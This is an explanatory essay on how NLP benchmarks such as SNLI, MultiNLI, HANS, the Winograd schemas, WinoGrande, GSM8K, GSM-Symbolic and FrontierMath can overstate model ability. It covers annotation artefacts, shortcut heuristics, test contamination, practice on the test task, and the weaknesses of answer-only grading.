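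Answering such questions seems to take knowledge of word meanings, grammar and everyday facts, so researchers treated the task as a test of language understanding in general. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) cites one researcher who thought solving the task perfectly would require human-level understanding of language.

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI, 2015) has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its makers showed online workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true. MultiNLI (2018) used the same method but took its starting sentences from more varied sources, including fiction, letters, telephone conversations and a report on the September 11 attacks.

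### Answering without the premise

In 2018 two groups ran partial-input tests on these datasets by training classifiers on the hypotheses alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, a simple program that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak and colleagues used InferSent, a neural network that had nearly matched the best systems on SNLI when it was given the premise too. The table shows the classifiers' accuracies in per cent.

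| Dataset | Always giving the commonest answer | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent, hypothesis only | Best system with both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 | 80.6 |

A classifier that saw only the hypothesis closed more than 60% of the gap between guessing and the best full system on SNLI, and a little under half of it on MultiNLI. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets in all, and the hypothesis-only classifier beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer on six. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used both sentences.

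The example of the dogs in the field comes from the instructions that SNLI's writers received, and it helps to explain these scores. The sample entailment replaces "dogs" with "animals" and the field with "outdoors". The sample neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and the sample contradiction puts the dogs on a couch. If a worker's caption is about a man playing a guitar on a beach, the quickest way to write an entailment is to follow the pattern and say that a person is outdoors with an instrument. For a neutral sentence, the worker can say that the man is playing to earn money, and for a contradiction, that he is sleeping or that nobody is playing.

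Gururangan and colleagues found these habits throughout the data. "Outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" were among the words most typical of entailments. Negations such as "nobody" and "no" pointed to contradictions. So did "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the captions mention dogs. Length was also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

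A classifier can learn such clues by counting. Poliak and colleagues measure how strongly a word $w$ points to a label $l$ as

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)} .$$

If "sleeping" appeared in 1,000 hypotheses and 800 of them were contradictions, answering "contradiction" whenever the word appeared would be right 80% of the time. In the guitar example, someone who can't see the caption can still correctly label all three hypotheses: "a person is outdoors with an instrument", "he is playing to earn money" and "nobody is playing".

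Researchers call these clues annotation artefacts. They are a problem because certain words go with certain answers far more often in the dataset than they would elsewhere. The clues don't make any single item wrong, since a dog really is an animal.

### Available shortcuts and used shortcuts

The partial-input tests show that a shortcut was available, but not that systems given both sentences used it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare training on such data to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A person who sees only half of each example has to rely on the giveaways, but one who sees the whole example may still learn to do the task properly.

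Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets into easy items, which fastText had answered correctly without seeing the premise, and hard items, which it had not. The best of the three systems they retrained with the premise included scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. On MultiNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on artefacts in the data.

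The gap is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it. Some easy items are easy for good reasons, such as the fact that dogs are animals. The hard items are the ones fastText got wrong, so a system that relied entirely on the same clues would also score close to zero on them. A system that gets 72.7% of them right must be using the premise much of the time.

Srikanth and Rudinger ran a more direct test using altered items. They chose SNLI items that a weak model could solve, either from the hypothesis alone or from word patterns, then rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. One hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise has her walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. The rewritten premise has the ox carrying her through the Sahara, which entails it. Because the hypothesis is unchanged, any artefacts in its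 wording now point to the wrong answer.

The test used RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on a large amount of text and then fine-tuned for a task. It scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set and averaged 73% on 300 altered items, so it was clearly using the premise. It scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% where a neutral item had become an entailment. These figures are rough because there were only 50 items of each kind, but a bias towards the original answer would explain both the lower average and the one bad result. A larger follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), covered more tasks and datasets and found that models given the full input may still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

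### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) guessed which shortcuts a system might have learned. They then built a test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), that any system using those shortcuts would fail.

All three of its shortcuts rely on word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. The broadest is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The second shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the third is to do so whenever it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

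Training on MultiNLI encourages all three shortcuts. In its training set, the broadest shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for only 261. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a system could get those right by learning a second shortcut about negation.

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates. One template is "The [noun] near the [noun] [verb]", which gives pairs such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". For each shortcut, they wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 items per template and 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a system couldn't reject a hypothesis just for being absurd. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant kinds of sentence,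 so a system wouldn't fail for lack of vocabulary.

The two halves of HANS make it possible to tell whether a system actually uses a shortcut that is available to it. A system that has trouble with the sentences should make mistakes in both halves, while one that follows the shortcut should be almost perfect where the answer is entailment and almost always wrong where it isn't. McCoy and colleagues found the second pattern in all four systems they tested. The strongest of these, BERT, is an earlier relative of RoBERTa and scored 84% on MultiNLI.

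| Shortcut | Example where it fails | BERT, shortcut right | BERT, shortcut wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word appears in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken run of words | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Complete grammatical unit | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

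Chance accuracy is 50% in every cell because HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into a single answer. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk averaged 76%. That is lower than people score on MultiNLI, but they were about equally accurate when the answer was entailment (75%) and when it was not (77%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT's accuracy varied by template. It was 39% when the premise joined two nouns with "and", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as when "The doctors visited the lawyer" was paired with "The lawyer visited the doctors". Other research suggests that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attribute the failures more to the training data than to the network, because almost nothing in MultiNLI trained BERT to use that distinction.

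However, the HANS results don't explain how BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. Only about 0.6% of MultiNLI's training pairs have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. If the test set is similar, the strict form of the shortcut can account for very few of BERT's correct answers, although a looser tendency to predict "entailment" when many words match could account for more.

McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT after adding 30,000 new items built from the HANS templates to its training data. The retrained model scored 100% on every part of HANS, but its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. MultiNLI therefore misses an important part of its target problem, since the original model scored almost as well without being able to identify who paid whom.

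The retrained BERT may have learned the templates more than the grammar. When the researchers withheld some templates from training, the model handled certain new kinds of sentence well and got others entirely wrong. Among comparison sentences from another group's dataset, its accuracy on those where the shortcut fails rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

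### Later models

Training BERT on MultiNLI in the ordinary way still produces the same failure. *UNMASK* (2026) reports average scores of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three parts of HANS where the shortcuts fail, and 52.4% overall. One training method designed to discourage shortcuts raised the overall score to 65.0%. The fine-tuned baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS items, though the correct share is half. Small general-purpose models can fail too. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, scored 52.3% after seeing a few worked examples.

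Much larger models took part in a related test in November 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from MultiNLI items and gave them to eight large language models. They gave the same treatment to items from ANLI, whose writers had tried to produce hypotheses that fooled the strong models of the time, which leaves less room for easy clues. For each model they worked out what share of its above-chance performance survived:

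$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on the original items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is accuracy on the altered ones and $c$ is chance. With three possible answers, a fall from 83% to 58% means that about half survived.

The seven models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70% on MultiNLI and between 14% and 29% on ANLI. A fine-tuned RoBERTa showed the same pattern, so the difference seems to come from the datasets. The eighth model, Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept about the same share on both (43% and 38%). This result comes from one model and 400 items per task, but it is the study's only sign of a system that behaves differently.

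MultiNLI has been on the internet for years, so the models might have recognised its items. To check this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of pre-training text for the premises and found that models did no better on items whose premises appeared there. They also collected 368 new items based on text from after September 1, 2026. When the nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on items written in MultiNLI's style than on items written without its best-known clues. The advantage reversed when the small words that carry those clues, such as "not", were removed instead.

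This is good evidence that today's models can exploit MultiNLI's artefacts when they have little other information, even without training on the dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger's argument implies that it doesn't show they do so when they have the whole sentence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that such tests reveal more about the benchmark than about the model.

The scores on unaltered items support the same conclusion. The fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 design, scores 87.8% on MultiNLI, ahead of GPT-4o at 81.5% and Grok 4.7 at 71.8%. The order is reversed on ANLI, where a larger RoBERTa scores 56.1%, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o and 77.9% for Grok 4.7. ANLI is somewhat unfair to RoBERTa, because its writers looked for items that fooled models of that generation. But judged by MultiNLI alone, language models would seem to have become worse at inference since 2019. A model's MultiNLI score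 depends a good deal on whether it has learned how that benchmark's writers and labellers used the three answers.

### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He wanted a test that was easier to grade and harder to pass using shortcuts. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example.

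A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two and contain a pronoun that refers to something different in each. In the best-known one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, or because "it" is too small. "It" is the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second. The test-taker is given one version, chosen at random, and has to say what "it" refers to.

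The two versions of a Winograd schema are almost identical, so any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word, such as which noun comes first, leads to the same answer for both, which is wrong for one of them. The changed word itself could be a clue, but the rules exclude pairs where it goes naturally with one of the nouns. They exclude, for example, a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Levesque therefore thought a system would need to know that a thing doesn't fit in a container if the thing is too big or the container too small, and to reason from that. He called such a test "Google-proof", because searching a large body of text shouldn't help much.

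The argument assumes that Levesque had thought of every way to pass the test without understanding. Some researchers doubted this early on. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email that engineers would find clever ways to solve this one kind of puzzle without solving the problem of understanding.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers the benchmark's history. Ernest Davis wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour, and the standard test set has only 273 sentences. In a 2016 competition, the best of six systems scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun problems. Progress came from language models trained on large amounts of text. One early method replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and picked the version to which the model gave the higher probability. It scored 63.7% in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached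 70.7% in 2019. Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% that May by fine-tuning BERT on similar puzzles, and by November a fine-tuned RoBERTa had scored 90.1%. People scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another.

### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) trained the system that scored 90.1%, using their own dataset, *WinoGrande*. They suspected that such scores overstated what machines understood, and they wanted a harder and much larger test.

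They asked Mechanical Turk workers to write pairs of sentences in the style of Winograd schemas, each built around a word from a randomly chosen how-to article so that the topics would vary. Other workers checked the results and accepted 53,000 questions out of 77,000. A filtering program called AfLite then removed questions that looked too easy for a machine:

1. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, discarded those, and used the model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
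2. They trained 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions, and had each one answer the questions outside its sample.
3. They removed the 500 questions that the classifiers answered correctly most often, counting only those with a success rate of at least 75%.
4. They repeated the last two steps until fewer than 500 questions qualified for removal.

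This left 12,282 questions. One of the removed questions describes a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting. A system can solve it by matching the positive word "exciting" to the noun that goes with "loved", without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. Across the dataset, such a pattern can be reliable enough for a simple classifier to learn, even if no person would notice it.

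RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test and people scored 94.0%. That gap comes partly from the method, since the filter removed the questions that were easiest for a model of RoBERTa's type. The filter may also have removed more than artefacts. RoBERTa scored no better than chance on the filtered test after training on the 9,248 filtered training questions, but reached 74.7% after training on about 10,000 questions from the unfiltered collection. If RoBERTa had learned only artefacts from the removed questions, they shouldn't have helped on the filtered test, unless some of those artefacts survived in it.

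Filtering also damaged Levesque's safeguard, because it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the filtered questions have no partner. They also found that some questions depend on word association, and that one states its own answer by mentioning round tables and square tablecloths just before asking which were square. A system called UNICORN reached 91.2% on WinoGrande about two years after the test was released.

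### Scoring in pairs

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, pointed out that the usual scoring marks each sentence in a pair separately. They gave credit only when a system got both sentences right, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. Under this scoring, a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande fell from 89.7% to 79.4% on the original Winograd schemas, and from 71.5% to 58.5% on the WinoGrande questions that still had partners.

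Some drop is unavoidable with stricter scoring, so its size means little by itself. The first comparison used 136 pairs, or 272 sentences. RoBERTa's 89.7% accuracy on individual sentences means it got 28 wrong, and its 79.4% accuracy on pairs means it failed 28. Every failed pair therefore contained exactly one error, which means that RoBERTa chose the same noun in both versions, even though the differing word should have changed its answer. In the other 108 pairs, it switched correctly, which it could not have done using only clues common to both sentences.

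Elazar and colleagues also ran two partial-input tests. In the first they deleted both nouns from the sentence, leaving something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the second they kept only the part with the pronoun. On the original schemas, RoBERTa got 40.4% of pairs right in the first test and 33.9% in the second, against 25% by chance. The first figure is hard to interpret because the system still received the two nouns as answer options. A person told that something doesn't fit because it is too large could also guess correctly between a trophy and a suitcase. The second figure is better evidence of artefacts, but it is far below the 79.4% RoBERTa scored on whole sentences.

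In their last experiment, Elazar and colleagues tested how much models know before any training on such puzzles. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the word that differs between paired sentences, and had each model choose between the two possible words. On WinoGrande, no model beat chance when scored in pairs. Models had also improved slowly as training questions were added, so the researchers concluded that most of the apparent progress came from training on thousands of similar questions. They object to such training because common sense involves too many facts for any training set to cover. For example, a model may learn from one question that steel is hard, but it will not learn anything about styrofoam from that question.

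Elazar and colleagues got better results on the original schemas. The best untrained model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 57.6% of those pairs right, more than twice chance. They give this result less weight because the original schemas contain artefacts, but the model got 54.8% even after they left out the schemas that other researchers had identified as solvable by word association. GPT-3, a much larger model, scored 77.7% on WinoGrande without fine-tuning, nearly as high as RoBERTa scored after training on 41,000 questions. It also scored 88.3% on the original schemas, but its training data included some of them. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 87.5% on WinoGrande with only a few examples in its prompt, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). These results make it hard to argue that the ability came only from training on the puzzles.

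### A flawed test or a real gain

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's organisers, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, conclude that the test was flawed. The organisers had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what "it" refers to, as people do. They now think language models do it another way. The schemas also covered only a small part of common sense, with almost nothing, for example, on what people believe about each other's beliefs. Models that picked the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation for that choice.

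One reason to think the gain is real is that word association, the best-documented flaw in the original test, solves too few sentences to explain a score of 90%. Researchers found that it could solve 37 of the 273, and a system that got all of those right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. RoBERTa also did about as well without those sentences, at 89.5% against 89.7%. Less obvious clues may have helped, but nobody has shown that they account for most of the score.

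There is also some evidence of transfer. RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande but not on COPA scored 84.4% on COPA, a test that asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. Training on WinoGrande and then COPA raised its score to 90.6%, from 86.4% with COPA training alone. COPA has no pronoun puzzles, so the model had learned something beyond the format. Sakaguchi and colleagues warn that the datasets may share artefacts, which would weaken this evidence.

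I think both readings are partly right, because they concern different problems. If the benchmark was meant to represent working out what pronouns refer to, the models had improved a great deal, and RoBERTa's correct switches in 108 of 136 pairs are hard to explain otherwise. But a few hundred sentences about pronouns could never have shown that a machine had common sense in general. That criticism of the test holds however good later models are, whereas Kocijan and colleagues' remark that language models often give nonsensical answers describes the systems of 2022 and earlier. They suggest checking whether a system can use the same knowledge in other settings. A system that knows why the trophy doesn't fit should also be able to follow a story about packing, or plan how to load a box.

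## Grade-school word problems and mathematical reasoning

In 2021 the largest language models still failed most arithmetic problems that a bright twelve-year-old could solve. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) released GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. OpenAI paid people to write about 8,500 problems, of which 1,319 form the test set. Each takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

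The grader checks only whether the last number in a system's response matches the stored answer. Cobbe and colleagues point out that this gives full marks to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

The target problem was multi-step mathematical reasoning. Each step is easy, but one mistake usually ruins the answer. Cobbe and colleagues took the low scores as evidence that even the largest models could not reason reliably over several steps. The benchmark seems to require working in steps. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored 20.6% when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when it had to give the answer at once. Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend in their results and estimated that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to reach 80%, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3.

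*TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% on GSM8K for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, helped by a second model that picked the best of its attempts. By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95%. Some researchers began to cite GSM8K scores as evidence that language models had learned to reason, while others suspected that the models had seen the questions during training.

### A second set of word problems

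Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, ran a replication test modelled on the one for ImageNet. Their employer, the data-labelling company Scale AI, paid people to write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one with that many steps. Other workers solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every review. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the team dropped more problems until the answer sizes matched. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k.

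The team also checked that the GSM1k problems were no harder than those in GSM8K. They showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and offered a reward for spotting the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. A third check used two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed. Both did about equally well on the two sets, but GPT-2's result is weak evidence because its largest version solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either.

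| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

By the Z-scores in the paper's full results, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on the new problems at the 5% level and two did significantly better. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences. Scores fell for nearly every size and version of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models, while those of the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models stayed about the same. Harder problems can't easily explain this pattern, because they should have lowered every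 model's score, as on ImageNet. Phi-3 medium lost 4.4 points, for example, but Mistral Large, which had almost the same GSM8K score, lost none.

To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would produce the text of the GSM8K test set:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to each piece of text after reading what comes before it, and $c$ is the number of characters. A model that has trained on a passage usually gives it a higher probability. Models with higher values tended to drop more on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03).

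That link is modest, and some models do not fit it. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but assigned the test set a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability and their scores hardly dropped, although their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues therefore think contamination explains only part of the drops. Developers may also have trained on very similar problems, or picked the model version that scored best on GSM8K (adaptive overfitting).

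The largest drop was eight points, but the best scores had risen by far more since 2021. Phi-2, which lost about six points, still solved half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that a strong enough model learns elementary reasoning even if it has seen the test.

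### The same problem with new numbers

A model that had learned fixed routines for the usual kinds of word problem might do well on GSM1k too. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, looked for such routines by altering the questions. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models.

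One of the original questions is about a child's toys. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62, so the tube holds 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. A new version might have 60 blocks, 45 animals, 30 rings and a total of 235. The tube then holds 100 balls, but the steps to solve the problem are the same.

Most of the models scored lower on the new versions of the problems. Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4% and Google's Gemma 2 9B from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o stayed almost the same (95% to 94.9%). Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models probably can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

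Many of these drops could be luck. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, reanalysed the results. Each model's original score comes from only 100 questions. If a model gets 88 of them right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.88 \times 0.12 / 100}$, or 3.2 percentage points, so a fall to 82% is within the usual margin of error. In separate statistical tests for each model, three did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better and 21 showed no significant difference. Some of those four significant results look doubtful, because the published results give Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B exactly the same GSM-Symbolic scores as their versions trained to follow instructions, which suggests a copying error.

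Pooling the models' results gave weak evidence of a general decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend a different test that treats the score on the 100 original questions as exact, but concede in an appendix that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

The new versions also contain larger numbers. The toy template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so it could never produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini correctly adds numbers of various sizes. They then estimated that the model would get all three sums in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ones. The 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic, though the estimate covers only one template.

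Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models and allowed for the fact that some templates are harder than others. Eight models changed significantly. The researchers then added a measure of how large the numbers in each question are,

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n ,$$

which is about 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.3 for the version with 235 toys. With $\gamma$ in the analysis, the change was no longer significant in half of those eight. Rewording the worked examples in the prompt also removed the effect for five of the eight, in all four wordings that they tried. A few small models do seem to have been fragile, but the test does not support a conclusion about language models in general.

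Longer problems separated the models more clearly. In one problem, the model must find the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that. A harder version adds a further price cut after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills. With two extra conditions of this kind, the instruction-following Gemma 2 9B fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o from 94.9% to 88%, while OpenAI's o1-preview rose from 92.7% to 94%. Longer problems do leave more room for arithmetic slips, as Ivanova and colleagues object, but that probably isn't enough to explain Gemma's fall. If the original problems took four steps and Gemma's only errors were independent slips, it should still solve about 70% of six-step problems and 63% of eight-step ones.

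### Irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues got their largest drops in accuracy by adding a statement that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 85% on the original questions to 18% on questions of this kind, GPT-4o's from 95% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 96% to 77.4%. Ivanova and colleagues found the drop statistically significant for every model.

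*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that many supposedly irrelevant statements in such questions are ambiguous. Apple had not released its questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new distracting statements, which gave 945 usable questions. On the full set, scores for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped about as much as those of the models of 2024 had. The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to judge which statements were truly irrelevant, and only 117 questions remained. One rejected statement gives last month's sale price for an item, which a reader might reasonably take into account. On the remaining questions, the drops were between zero and two points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

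This weakens the 2024 result, because the test used the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple's paper came out. But the filter is biased if language models share a tendency to treat certain details as relevant, because a language model acting as judge will then throw out the questions that expose that tendency. Some of the 2024 errors were also plain mistakes. In one question, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the solver must work out what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

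### Practising for the test

Developers can also raise a score by training a model on many problems like those in the test, without using the test questions themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They don't regard it as cheating, and GSM8K comes with its own training problems for this purpose. For *TinyGSM*, researchers had GPT-3.5 write a large set of problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions in Python code. Fine-tuning on these raised a small model's GSM8K score from 44.6% to 68.2%.

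Hardt suggests fine-tuning all models on the same material before a test, because models that have had different amounts of practice are hard to compare. He and his colleagues tried this on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Without the fine-tuning, newer models seemed more accurate than older ones trained with the same amount of compute. After equal practice, old and new models followed the same relationship between compute and accuracy. Accuracy had also seemed to jump once models reached a certain size, but after practice it began to rise in much smaller models. The smaller models had apparently known more than their scores reflected, but were unused to this kind of test.

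*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared how models rank on GSM8K and on MathQA, another collection of word problems. The rankings disagreed considerably at first but agreed much better after every model had practised through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), with no extra training data.

Whether practice counts as progress depends on the target problem. A model that has practised word problems is better at word problems, and some of the benefit can carry over to other tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found, by training more than 500 models, that choosing training documents for their similarity to benchmark examples improved performance as much as doubling the compute used with a strong standard dataset. When the examples came from benchmarks other than those used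 for testing, the method still matched or beat the standard datasets. But someone who cites a GSM8K score as evidence of general reasoning needs to show that the model also does well on problems it has not practised.

### Final answers and proofs

Mathematicians mostly write proofs, and a grader that checks only a final number can't mark them. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition with six problems that require full proofs. They began within hours of the problems' release, before solutions could have reached any training data. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two judges with olympiad experience marked each proof out of seven points.

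At the time, leading models matched top students in competitions that mark only the final answer. On the olympiad, a version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the competition had the highest average, 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven averaged 2.0 or less, under 5% of the available points.

The olympiad is also harder than the final-answer competitions, so the marking can't explain the whole gap. But the errors do suggest that training on final answers affected the models' proofs. Models often checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held, which is enough to guess a number but proves nothing. They almost always presented their solutions as complete, and o3-mini often skipped crucial steps by calling them trivial. One problem asked for every positive whole number $k$ that makes a certain expression an integer.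 A model called QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers qualify, but then gave only the number 2 as its final answer. Developers usually train such models to put one answer in a box so that a program can check it.

Replacing the human judges with automatic ones did not work well either. Given the marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while the humans had given them 0.9. The best of the three automatic judges, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but favoured OpenAI's models.

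Models from early 2025 received these low marks. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that AI systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which also marks full proofs. According to NDTV, seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The problems were new, so the systems could not have memorised the solutions.

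### FrontierMath

As models approached perfect scores on older benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath in 2024. Mathematicians wrote its very hard problems for it, and Epoch AI keeps most of them private. A program checks only the final answers, though these are usually too complicated to guess. The benchmark therefore doesn't test proofs.

Keeping problems private protects against leaks only if the people who hold them can be trusted. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved almost none. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known this. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the material, and that it was holding some problems back from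 OpenAI as a check. Nobody showed that OpenAI broke the promise, but a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for instance by collecting similar practice problems or by choosing between versions of a model according to their scores.

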